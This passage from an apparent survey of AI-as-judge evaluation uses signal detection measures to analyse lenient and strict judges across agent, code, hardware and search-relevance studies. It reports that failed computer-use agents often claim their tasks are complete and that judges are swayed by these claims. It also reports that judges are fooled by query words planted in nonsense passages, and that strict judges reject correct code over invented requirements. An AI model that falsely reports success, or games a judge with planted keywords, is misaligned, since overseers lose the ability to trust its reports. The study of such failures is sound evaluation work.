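The theory predicts that a change in the incentive to say "yes" should change c but not d′. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this by asking six open-weight models, before and after post-training, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Some prompts gave the share of AI-written texts as 20%, and others as 80%. Changing the stated share moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share.

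Discrimination was less stable than the theory requires. On average, d′ changed by 0.14, in no consistent direction, and the change was reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons. Only 14 comparisons had reasonably varied answers in both conditions, and c changed reliably in all of them, while d′ did so in 3. Laubrock concludes that the prediction "held approximately".

In the same study, swapping the order of the two answer options moved c by 0.78 on average. That is more than the distance between judge A's bar and the midpoint, so a value of c describes a model together with its prompt. Laubrock also found that several models had a negative d′, meaning they rated human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Moving the bar can't fix this, because the bar's position isn't the cause.

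The theory also assumes a single scale of evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether the gap between the scores a model gives its two possible answers acts as such a scale. In simple visual comparisons and a memory task, the gap followed the pattern the theory predicts. For example, as the evidence in the image became stronger, the gap widened when the model was right and narrowed when it was wrong. In complex visual reasoning, a wider gap still predicted a correct answer, but the full pattern did not appear. Judging an essay or an agent's work seems closer to the complex case.

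Dong and colleagues found that the evidence may be less finely graded than the bell curves suggest. They asked models whether using a particular tool would be wise, such as a humidifier in a dry room, and used fixed rules to score how much it would help, from −3 to +3. In the 21 models whose bar for saying "yes" they could locate well, the share of "yes" answers jumped just below zero and was roughly flat on either side. No model was reliably more likely to approve a very helpful action than a slightly helpful one. However, the judges that Saha and colleagues tested did respond to degree, accepting fewer irrelevant articles from low ranks than from high ranks.

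A high c can also come from a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question so that "No" meant approval. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for answering "No". The other 12 were reluctant in both versions. A tester can run the same check by asking a judge whether an output is acceptable and then, separately, whether it is defective.

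**Equal variance.** The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. To check this, the tester needs a graded score, such as the probability that the judge gives to "accept", and calculates H and F at many cut-offs. Plotting z(H) against z(F) should then give a straight line. Its slope, *s*, is the spread of the evidence among defective outputs divided by the spread among sound ones, so equal variance means a slope of 1.

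*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this slope for three small models answering trivia and search questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84 across 42 conditions. A human check later showed that the automatic marking had missed many correct answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) corrected the labels, added a fourth model and found slopes from 0.78 to 1.18 on the trivia questions, with one model close to 1. The corrections explain little of the difference, since they moved the trivia slopes by at most about 0.04. The two papers also grouped the probabilities differently, which probably matters more. The plotted lines were very nearly straight, which supports the assumption that the curves are bell-shaped but not the assumption that they are equally wide.

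The slope can decide whether A and B are really equally good. When the curves differ in width, the usual replacement for d′ is:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × (z(H) − *s* × z(F))

With a slope of 0.78, dₐ is 2.29 for A and 2.02 for B, but with a slope of 1.18, it is 2.07 for A and 2.25 for B. No one can tell which slope is correct from accept-or-reject verdicts alone. Cacioli's slopes also come from models answering questions, and the slopes may differ when a model judges someone else's output. A large difference in c between two judges is good evidence that one is more lenient, but a modest difference in d′ may only reflect unequal variance.

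Graded scores also let us measure discrimination without choosing a single cut-off. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sound output scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one. Laubrock converts AUC to d′ with the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC). For judges A and B, a d′ of 2.17 corresponds to an AUC of 0.94.

### What changes with the base rate

Suppose that judges A and B now score 900 sound and 100 defective outputs of the same kinds as before, and that their prompts don't mention the base rate. Judge A makes 30 false acceptances and 45 false rejections, while judge B makes 5 false acceptances and 270 false rejections. In the table, an acceptance counts as a score of 1 and a rejection as 0.

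| | A, 50% sound | A, 90% sound | B, 50% sound | B, 90% sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| FRR | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| d′ | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| c | −0.56 | −0.56 | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Share of errors that are false acceptances | 86% | 40% | 14% | 2% |
| Mean signed difference | +0.125 | −0.015 | −0.125 | −0.265 |

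Judge A now looks much more accurate than judge B. With a base rate of 10%, the two accuracy figures would swap. The better choice depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is.

The share of errors changes even though the judge has not. For a base rate *b*, it is:

share = (1 − *b*) × FAR ÷ ((1 − *b*) × FAR + *b* × FRR)

Most of judge A's errors are false acceptances only when the base rate is below FAR ÷ (FAR + FRR), or about 86%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff could compare the share of errors that are false acceptances across judges because every judge marked the same 600 answers. Comparing that share across benchmarks with different base rates can be misleading.

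The mean signed difference even changes sign. At a base rate of 90%, judge A passes 88.5% of outputs, slightly below the true rate, although it still accepts 30% of defective outputs.

The same reversal seems to occur in Yu and colleagues' results. When Llama-3.2-3B had only two labels, it overrated 18.8% of the passages in the 2019 collection and underrated 11.1%, which looks lenient. These figures and the reported Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, imply that only about 27% of the passages were relevant. Llama would then have accepted about 26% of the irrelevant passages and rejected about 41% of the relevant ones, so its error rates would lean toward strictness.

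FAR, FRR, J, balanced accuracy, d′ and c do not depend on the base rate. Accuracy, F1, κ, the share of errors, the mean signed difference, and the shares overrated and underrated all change with it.

All of these measures depend on the kinds of outputs tested. If a tester replaced two-thirds of the defective outputs with obvious nonsense that judge A always rejects, judge A's FAR would fall from 30% to about 10%. Its d′ would rise to 2.93 and its c would move from −0.56 to −0.18, so it would look better and stricter even though it hadn't changed. Values of c are comparable only between judges that scored the same items.

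| Question | Measure | Does it change with the base rate? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the judge make each error? | FAR and FRR, with intervals | No |
| Where does it set its bar? | c | No |
| How well does it tell sound outputs from defective ones? | d′, or AUC if it gives graded scores | No |
| How much of a true gap between two models will its scores show? | J, or balanced accuracy | No |
| Which error will be more common in this set of outputs? | Share of errors that are false acceptances | Yes |
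| How far are its grades from human grades? | Mean signed difference, with the shares overrated and underrated | Yes |

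## When judges accept irrelevant or weak outputs, and why

Several studies have found judges that accept weak outputs more readily than they reject sound ones, on tasks such as checking whether an agent finished its job, marking answers and reviewing feedback on code. Many of these studies report counts or shares of errors, so part of the apparent leniency may come from how common weak outputs were in the test data.

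### Unfinished agent runs

Sun and colleagues built the OSReward benchmark to test whether judges can tell if a computer-using agent did what the user asked. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models carried out tasks on live websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, in runs of up to 100 steps. Human labellers passed 440 of the 1,019 runs and failed the other 579. Each of the 27 judges read the task, the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots, then answered "success" or "fail".

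Sun and colleagues report three false acceptances for every false rejection across the judges, falling to about two for the strongest judges. The set contains 579 failures and 440 successes, so a judge with equal error rates would make about 1.3 false acceptances per false rejection. The base rate therefore explains only a small part of the imbalance. Averaged over the 27 judges, the false acceptance rate is 23% and the false rejection rate is 7%, which gives more than four false acceptances per false rejection on this set.

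Of the 27 judges, 23 accepted failed runs at a higher rate than they rejected successful ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate, was nearly balanced, accepting 11% of failed runs and rejecting 9% of successful ones. At the other extreme, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 54% of failed runs and rejected only 0.2% of successful ones.

Sun and colleagues also had a strong model sort the errors by type, and people then checked its labels. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. One such task required the command "git status", which never appears in the terminal. GPT-5.2, however, rejected 27% of successful runs and accepted 8% of failed ones, and more than 70% of its errors were false rejections. Accepting unfinished tasks therefore can't be its most common error, although the paper says it is for every judge.

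The lean toward acceptance was larger on a subset of 284 hard runs, where the average FAR was 59% and the average FRR was 22%. Human labellers had disagreed on most of these runs. Many of the failed runs in the subset have records that look like those of finished tasks, so the rates are likely to be lower on ordinary runs.

The same bias appeared on OSWorld, an older benchmark with automatic checks. Most of the runs there were successful, which gave judges more chances to make false rejections than false acceptances, yet 88% of the errors made by eight judges were false acceptances. Some of these may be mistakes in the checks rather than in the judges' verdicts.

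### Invalid feedback and wrong answers

The judges that Jain and colleagues asked to review programming feedback were even more lenient. Six models wrote 5,973 comments on students' programs, and human experts marked 453 of them as invalid, usually because the suggestion was wrong and sometimes because it referred to code that wasn't there. Most judges had an FAR above 75% and an FRR below 4%. A judge with exactly those rates has a c of −1.2, about twice as far from the midpoint as judge A in the earlier example. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

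Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid comments and 16.2% of the valid ones, both the highest rates of any judge. Its d′ of about 1.07 is practically the same as that of the judge with the typical rates, so by this measure it was no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. It was stricter than the other judges, but still lenient, with a c of −0.45.

The prompt may have contributed to these results because its only worked example shows a valid comment. An example of an invalid comment might have made the judges stricter.

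The bias toward accepting is milder when judges only have to decide whether a program works. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with the results of running the code. Qwen Coder 3B, the best of the small open models, accepted 36% of the wrong programs and rejected 22% of the right ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rates were 23% and 16%. GPT-4.1-mini is much better at telling right programs from wrong ones (a d′ of 1.7 against 1.1), but its threshold for accepting a program is nearly the same (a c of −0.13 against −0.21).

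Judges still lean toward accepting wrong answers even when they can see the correct one. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general-reasoning questions. Two models, one of which was also a judge, wrote the answers, and each judge saw the reference answer alongside the one it was marking. The three best judges were right about 89% of the time, and 60–65% of their errors were false acceptances.

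That share probably understates how lenient the judges were, because the models being marked answered most questions correctly on at least some of the datasets. On one set of arithmetic problems, those models scored 95% and 82%. If three-quarters of all the answers were correct, the FAR would be about 26% and the FRR about 5%.

However, this study's labels may have the opposite effect and inflate the number of false acceptances. Software extracted each final answer and compared it with the reference, and it marked the response wrong if it couldn't extract an answer. If the response was in fact correct, a judge that accepted it would be recorded as making a false acceptance. This may have happened on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, where the three best judges all scored between 79.3% and 79.6%, as one would expect if the same few faulty labels limited them all.

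### Irrelevant search passages

Yu and colleagues asked four open models whether search passages were relevant, yes or no. The models overrated 19–45% of the passages and underrated only 2–11%. But most passages were irrelevant, so more could be overrated than underrated. The table extends the earlier calculation for Llama-3.2-3B to all four models and both collections, using the implied share of relevant passages, about 27% for 2019 and 15% for 2020.

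| Judge | Overrated, 2019 / 2020 | Underrated, 2019 / 2020 | Implied FAR, 2019 / 2020 | Implied FRR, 2019 / 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% / 45% | 4% / 2% | 52% / 52% | 14% / 11% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21% / 23% | 6% / 3% | 28% / 27% | 23% / 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% / 22% | 7% / 4% | 29% / 26% | 28% / 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% / 19% | 11% / 6% | 26% / 22% | 41% / 42% |

Gemma was clearly lenient, Qwen slightly lenient, Mistral close to balanced, and Llama strict. All four would still produce more false acceptances than false rejections on passages like these, because so many such passages are irrelevant. Some of the disagreement may also be about what counts as relevant. The human grade "related" counts as irrelevant when the four grades are reduced to two, but a model asked only for a yes or no might reasonably accept a related passage.

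The models were no less confident when they were wrong. In the yes-or-no test, each model gave its verdicts an average probability above 95%, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. A tester would therefore rarely catch a wrongly accepted passage by looking for low probabilities.

These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their error rates may be a poor guide to those of larger judges. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, including several large ones, on 4,222 passages from two later collections. People had judged 33% of the passages relevant. Given a short prompt, Command-R+ called 84% of them relevant, GPT-4 53% and GPT-4o 32%. Together with the reported precision, these figures imply an FAR of about 77% for Command-R+, 35% for GPT-4 and 15% for GPT-4o.

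GPT-4o was strict, with an implied FRR of about 33%. GPT-4 also became strict when prompted to explain its verdict. Its FAR fell to about 15%, while its FRR rose from about 11% to more than a third. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine the direction of the bias. These results also don't show how the newest models behave, since GPT-4o dates from May 2024.

### Relying on the output's own account

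Sun and colleagues attribute their judges' leniency to the agent's written account of its work. A failed run often ends with the agent stating that the task is complete, and a judge that relies mainly on the text tends to accept it. They tested this reliance by changing one part of the judges' input at a time.

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | 22.7% | −7.2 percentage points |
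| Remove the reasoning but keep the actions | 11.6% | −1.8 percentage points |
| Show a different selection of screenshots | 5–7% | less than half a point |
| Sample the verdict again from the same input | 6–9% | little change |

The judges depend much more on the text than on the choice of screenshots, but this doesn't prove that the agent's claims make them lenient. The change that altered 22.7% of verdicts also removed the record of the agent's actions, including anything it typed, and the judges became less accurate without it. Removing only the reasoning altered about half as many verdicts. If the agent's claims made the judges lenient, removing them should lower the FAR, but Sun and colleagues report only how many verdicts changed, not in which direction. A tester could check this by deleting only the closing claim of success and measuring both error rates again.

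Other results fit the explanation without proving it. On the hard runs, judges caught planning mistakes, which are visible in the agent's text, more easily than mistakes in clicking or reading the screen. On OSWorld, false acceptances rose from 20% to 37% in runs longer than 16 steps, though these figures appear to be shares of all runs, not FARs. Sun and colleagues suggest that five screenshots are too few to confirm that a long task is finished. But on OSReward as a whole, accuracy showed no trend as the number of screenshots rose from one to sixteen.

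A judge marking a worked answer can be misled in a similar way. Laddha and colleagues asked their judges for either a one-word verdict on the final answer or step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. On a set of varied arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-3B was 96% accurate with one word and 85.5% accurate with reasoning. Most of the added errors were on solutions with plausible steps but a wrong result. Laddha and colleagues think the judge followed the solution's reasoning instead of checking the answer. However, the one-word prompt also told the judge to look only at the final answer, so that instruction may matter as much as the length of the reasoning.

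Jain and colleagues' design may have had the same weakness. Each judge saw the feedback and a corrected program, both written by the same model. If that model had misunderstood the student's mistake, its corrected program could easily repeat the misunderstanding and make the feedback look right.

### Matching the words of the query

Alaofi and colleagues read passages that models had wrongly accepted and noticed that many contained the words of the query without answering it. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query words on average, compared with 69% for the irrelevant passages it rejected and 74% for the relevant passages it accepted. This suggests that the presence of query words may lead models to accept irrelevant passages, but passages that share many words with a query may also be closer to its subject and therefore harder to judge.

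To test whether query words alone could make a passage seem relevant, Alaofi and colleagues inserted each of 53 queries at a random point in a nonsense passage of 100 randomly chosen words. With the short prompt, GPT-4 rated about 14 of the 53 passages (26%) "perfectly relevant", the highest grade. Scattering the query words separately misled GPT-4 less often than inserting the whole query, and GPT-4o was largely unaffected by either.

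All nine models generally did worse on real but irrelevant passages, a more realistic test, than on the nonsense. But with the short prompt, GPT-4 mostly raised these passages by one grade, to "related", which wouldn't count as a false acceptance under the usual cut-off. Word overlap can therefore inflate grades a lot but affect accept-or-reject verdicts less.

Yu and colleagues separated the meaning of an answer from its wording by adding text to irrelevant passages, which both people and the model being tested had graded 0. For the goldfish query described earlier, one added sentence was about orange fish that keep getting bigger, and another only listed "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together. A third version added the bare query. Only the first addition should raise the grade, but listing the query words also raised many grades. Qwen mostly kept these passages at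 0, whereas Gemma treated them much like the ones that now contained an answer. Adding the bare query had the strongest effect, and Gemma gave most of these passages the highest grade. Mistral and Qwen were relatively resistant.

Most models gave a grade of 1 or 2 to passages that contained a real answer but not the query words. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise relevance without those words. But these passages fit the usual definition of grade 2 quite well, since it covers answers that may be unclear or hidden among other material, so only a grade of 0 or 1 looks too low. The evidence that query words alone can raise a grade is stronger than the evidence that models miss an answer when those words are absent.

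Yu and colleagues also rewrote passages to be shorter or longer while keeping the meaning. The shorter versions consistently received lower grades. Lengthening passages raised grades that had started low but sometimes lowered grades that had started high. This last pattern could be partly noise, since a passage already at the bottom of the scale can only move up.

### Avoiding the lowest grade

Judges that use a scale often seem to underuse its lowest grade. In Yu and colleagues' four-grade test, the models overrated 45–67% of passages and underrated 5–12%. Most of the overrated passages were irrelevant but received one of the middle grades.

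*RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of what models remember about users, found the same pattern in answer grading. Its judges could grade an answer as correct, over-informative, incomplete or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 made 96 errors as a judge, and in 62 of them it gave a wrong answer too much credit. It called 30 wrong answers incomplete, which was its most common error, 21 correct and 11 over-informative. Calling a wrong answer incomplete makes no difference if both grades count as rejection, but the other 32 errors still would.

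Reluctance to give the lowest grade can't fully explain why models accept irrelevant passages. A yes-or-no judge has no middle grade to choose, so if this reluctance were the main problem, the yes-or-no test should have produced fewer false acceptances. Yu and colleagues found that it produced more than the four-grade test did once those grades were converted to relevant or irrelevant. Many of the inflated grades were below the cut-off, so those passages still counted as irrelevant.

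Some models can rank outputs better than their grades suggest. Yu and colleagues also asked the models to pick the better of two passages and showed each pair in both orders. The models preferred the worse passage both times in only 4–10% of pairs, although they contradicted themselves in another 24–45%. On OSReward, Sun and colleagues asked judges to grade how closely successful runs had stuck to the task. The judges gave nearly all of them the top grade, but they ranked the runs somewhat better than they graded them. Part of this leniency therefore comes from where the judges set the cutoffs between grades.

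### Being unable to tell

A judge may also accept a bad answer because it can't solve the problem itself. Soboroff (2024) makes a related argument about search in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, arguing that judging a document's relevance is the same task as retrieving relevant documents. A judge can therefore do no better than a search system built on the same model, so the judge's ability limits what an evaluation can measure.

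A judge that can't tell sound outputs from defective ones should make errors in both directions. If it guesses evenly, it will accept half of each. It will be lenient only if it also tends to accept outputs when it is unsure. Thakur and colleagues' estimates suggest that most of their trivia judges had this tendency.

OSReward's hard runs fit this account. The average error rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.2 on the full set but only 0.6 on the hard runs, so the judges lost most of their ability to tell success from failure. Their threshold stayed lenient, with a c of about −0.4 on the full set and −0.5 on the hard runs, so most of the added errors were false acceptances. These figures are rough because they come from averages over very different judges.

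Solving problems and judging answers are also partly separate skills. Jain and colleagues rate Gemini 2.5 Pro as excellent at writing feedback, yet it accepted 46.5% of the invalid comments. The judges in Laddha and colleagues' test could see the correct answer, so they didn't have to solve anything, but their errors still leaned toward acceptance. A more direct test would be to have each judge solve the problems first, then compare its FAR on the ones it got right and the ones it got wrong.

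A judge that can't tell good outputs from bad ones may reject most of them instead of accepting them. GPT-5.2 also lost nearly all of its ability to tell success from failure on OSReward's hard runs, but it rejected 70% of the successful runs and accepted only 23% of the failed ones.

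## When judges reject sound outputs, and why

GPT-5.2 rejected 27% of successful agent runs, which was unusual among judges of computer use. Strictness is common among judges that review code, but it is harder to establish how common, because benchmarks label some defective programs as correct.

### Correct hardware modules

Mahmud showed twelve models a specification and one hardware module at a time, and asked whether the module met the specification. In total, the models made 325 false rejections on 114 correct modules and 59 false acceptances on their 114 faulty counterparts. The two classes are the same size, so the base rate can't explain this ratio of 5.5 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B made about half of the false acceptances, and without it the ratio is almost 10 to 1.

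| Judge | FAR | FRR | Median length of a correct answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% | 555 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 477 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 903 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 384 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 431 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 620 |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 874 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 70 |
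| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 79 |

All the models except Llama missed few faults and differed mainly in how many correct modules they rejected. Claude Haiku 5.5 made only five or six errors in each setting, too few to show a directional bias. Every other model rejected correct modules more readily than it accepted faulty ones.

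GPT-4.1 and Llama have similar accuracy (70% and 66%) for different reasons. Their error rates imply that GPT-4.1 is better at telling sound outputs from weak ones (a d′ of about 1.9, compared with 0.9 for Llama), but that its decision threshold is further from the midpoint (a c of +1.2, compared with +0.2). With the same d′ and a threshold at the midpoint, GPT-4.1 would be right about 83% of the time.

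A judge that rejects most modules will also reject most faulty ones, whether or not it identifies what is wrong with them. To check for this, Mahmud had other models compare each explanation with the real defect, and a person reviewed every explanation those models marked as false. GPT-4.1 named the real defect in 103 of the 112 faulty modules it rejected, so its low FAR mostly reflects faults it found. Llama did so in only 47 of 84.

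The five models that reject more than a quarter of correct modules typically answer in fewer than 100 tokens (words or parts of words), including any hidden reasoning. The others use at least 380 tokens and reject no more than 16%. A likely cause is therefore too little reasoning before the verdict. Putting the reason before the verdict made several of the short-answer models less strict.

Wrong labels seem to explain few of the false rejections. One module labelled correct turned out to conflict with its own specification, and all twelve models rejected it, but that accounts for only 12 of the 325 false rejections. The other modules labelled correct passed their tests. They could still have defects on untested inputs, but if many did, Claude Haiku 5.5 would probably have rejected more than two.

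### What the judges object to

Mahmud traces the false rejections to misapplied rules, invented requirements and objections to permitted coding styles. One correct module shifts a 4-bit number and stores the result in an 8-bit wire. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it with 98% confidence, on the grounds that the shift would cut the result to 4 bits. In Verilog, the language of these modules, the 8-bit destination sets the width, so no bits are lost.

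Other judges required a particular delay or reset style that wasn't in the specification, or treated constructs as errors even though they are legal in SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were both right to reject one faulty module, but they did so because of a legal construct and missed its real fault, a reset that didn't wait for the clock.

Mahmud sorted the 86 false rejections made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and both settings of Claude Haiku 5.5 into four groups. In 38, the judge misapplied a rule or misread the logic. Another 30 concerned timing or resets, and 15 were objections to legal constructs. In the remaining three, the judge's explanation contradicted its verdict. GPT-4.1 mini made 61 of the 86, so these proportions mostly describe one model.

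Jin and Chen similarly categorized 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting ordinary software labelled correct. Of these, 48% alleged a general logic error, often without an input that would reveal it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% alleged a boundary mistake, such as an off-by-one error, and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about speed or style were rare. The count relies on the labels being correct, so some of the alleged errors may be real.

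### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen claim that asking a judge to explain its verdict and fix the code makes it reject more correct programs. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small on over 700 short Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task had a correct and a buggy program. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no", another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was "no".

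Farrag's averages of their results show that the false rejection rate rose from 41.9% with the verdict-only prompt to 60.7% with the fullest one, while the false acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The false rejection rate rose for every model on every benchmark, by 3.8 to 52 percentage points. The largest rise was for GPT-4o on MBPP, where the fullest prompt removed nearly all of its 19 false acceptances but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451.

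Asking only for an explanation had a less consistent effect than the combined request. It more than doubled GPT-4o's FRR on two of the three benchmarks, but Gemini's hardly changed and Mistral's fell on all three.

The fullest prompt required the verdict first, so the written explanation could not have informed it. It also required further work only after a "no", which may have suggested that a fault was likely. Jin and Chen did not test a version that required as much work after a "yes".

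### Newer models and wrong labels

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models from different companies, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The false rejection rate fell at each step from the original study to the most carefully labelled set.

| Models and labels | FRR, verdict only | FRR, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
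| Six newer models, same programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels checked with stronger tests, Java programs added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, disputed labels checked against the written task | 3.7% | 5.9% |

With the fullest prompt, the FRR fell by 54.8 percentage points. About 40 of those points came with the change of models, though Farrag also used different sampling settings and system prompts, which may account for some of the drop. The remaining 14 points came mostly from better labels. Proportionally, however, the labels matter at least as much, because the FRR fell to a third of its original value with the change of models, and then to less than a third of that with the later steps.

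The original labels had serious faults. MBPP's released test code defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded counted as passing. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 tasks, so the same program wrongly labeled correct could count against a judge several times. Eight such programs appeared a total of 46 times.

One MBPP task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The program labeled correct returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A judge that rejects this program is right, but the original scoring counts the verdict as a false rejection.

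The check with stronger tests lowered the FRR by more than the table suggests, because Farrag added Java programs at the same step and the models were stricter on those. On the three Python benchmarks alone, weighted equally, it fell from about 20% to 14%.

Even this check left many defective programs among the "correct" ones. Farrag tried more inputs on every "correct" program that a model had rejected when given the fullest prompt. These and related checks found defects in 79 of the 424 programs that had passed the stronger tests. Models gave a usable fix with 406 of their rejections of "correct" programs, and 285 of those rejections were right because the program was defective.

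The final FRR of 5.9% may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in rejected programs. Any defective program that every model accepted would still count as a correct acceptance. The figure also depends on how strictly "correct" is defined. Twenty-nine of the excluded programs fail only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for Java to store. If they count as correct, the FRR is 8.7%.

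Wrong labels can't explain most of the original result. If one in five of the original "correct" programs was defective, roughly the share Farrag found among distinct programs, and the original models rejected all of those, the models would still have rejected about half of the truly correct ones. Farrag didn't rescore the original answers with the corrected labels, so the effects of models and labels can't be separated exactly.

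The newer models are still more likely to reject a correct program than to accept a buggy one. Under the fullest prompt, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs (FRR) and accepted 0.8% of buggy ones (FAR). This bias may be weaker in practice, because the bugs were planted and real ones may be harder to spot.

The fullest prompt still raises the false rejection rate, but by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2) instead of 18.8. The relative increase is similar, since in both studies the fullest prompt produces about one and a half times as many false rejections as the verdict-only prompt.

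Stronger models may be less affected. Before the final correction of labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of programs labeled correct when given the fullest prompt, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Switching from the verdict-only prompt to the fullest one raised the rejection rate by 1.9 percentage points for Opus and 7.8 for Haiku.

### Human-written code

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight older models to judge Java and Python functions written by people and by the same models. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, was lenient on Java, accepting 50% of wrong functions and rejecting 28% of correct ones. It was strict on Python, accepting 35% of wrong functions and rejecting 54% of correct ones.

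The model and prompt were the same, so the direction of the bias changed with the language and the set of functions. But GPT-4-turbo could barely distinguish correct functions from incorrect ones in either language (d′ was about 0.6 for Java and 0.3 for Python), so its bias is a poor guide to that of a capable judge.

Farrag summarises the study by Crupi and colleagues as showing that judges underestimate the correctness of human-written code. The researchers kept a problem only if its human-written solution passed the tests, so the human-written functions included no known failures and the result concerns only false rejection. A judge that rejected half of all functions at random would also appear to underestimate the correctness of human-written code.

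Crupi and colleagues also read a sample of the errors. In some false rejections, the judge had marked down correct code for being inefficient, although it was asked only whether the code worked. They suggest that a limited view of the surrounding project may also cause errors. The judge saw only a description and a single function, and some functions in the benchmark depend on other code.

### The same judge on different tasks

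Sun and colleagues and Mahmud tested three of the same models, on computer-use runs and hardware modules respectively.

| Judge | Computer-use runs: FAR / FRR | c | Hardware modules: FAR / FRR | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% / 2.5% | −0.55 | 2.6% / 11.4% | +0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% / 9.8% | −0.10 | 0.9% / 5.3% | +0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% / 12.7% | −0.01 | 3.5% / 28.9% | +0.63 |

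Claude Sonnet 4.6 is lenient on computer-use runs, where it accepts 97.5% of successes but rejects only 80.3% of failures, and strict on hardware. GPT-5.4 is balanced on computer-use runs and very strict on hardware. Someone who chose Sonnet for hardware review because it rarely rejected successful computer-use runs would get more than four times the rate of false rejections they expected.

Because the items differ, the rise in c doesn't prove that a model applied a stricter threshold. Faulty modules may be easier to recognise than failed runs, which could explain all of Gemini's shift, since its FRR also fell. That difference can't explain why Sonnet and GPT-5.4 rejected more sound outputs. Either they applied a stricter threshold to hardware, or correct modules were harder for them to recognise as correct than successful runs were.

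The type of material alone doesn't determine the direction of a judge's bias. When judging whether code works, GPT-4.1 mini leaned slightly toward accepting the programs in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, but it was one of the strictest judges of Mahmud's modules.

Judges of computer-use runs can also be too strict. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a judge that accepts runs scoring at least 0.75. Human checks found no outright failures and five partial successes among 480 accepted runs, and 25 full successes among 480 rejected runs.

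The sample contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs, so it doesn't give the error rates directly. The reported 97% agreement across all runs implies that the judge accepted about 53% of them. If partial successes count as defective, the judge's false acceptance rate would be about 1% and its false rejection rate about 4.5%, which would make it slightly strict.

Models also judge differently when the task and prompt are the same. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy et al., 2026) asked four models whether answers to questions about human rights were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Experts had labelled 711 answers as only partly consistent, but the judges had to choose between "aligned" and "misaligned". GPT-4o-mini called 62% of these answers misaligned, while Fanar, a model from Qatar, called 91% aligned.

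Raad and colleagues score each judge by subtracting the percentage of items it called misaligned from the percentage it called aligned, so a higher score means a more lenient judge. With the same instructions, the scores were −24.6 for GPT-4o-mini, −10.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +5.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast and +81.6 for Fanar. Adding four worked examples to the prompt did not change the order, which they take as evidence that the bias comes from the model and not the prompt. But the examples lowered Fanar's score by 29 points, so the prompt also affects how lenient a judge is.

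The direction of a judge's bias therefore depends on the combination of model, task and prompt. A result from one combination is weak evidence about another, even if the model is the same.

### Wording and visible evidence

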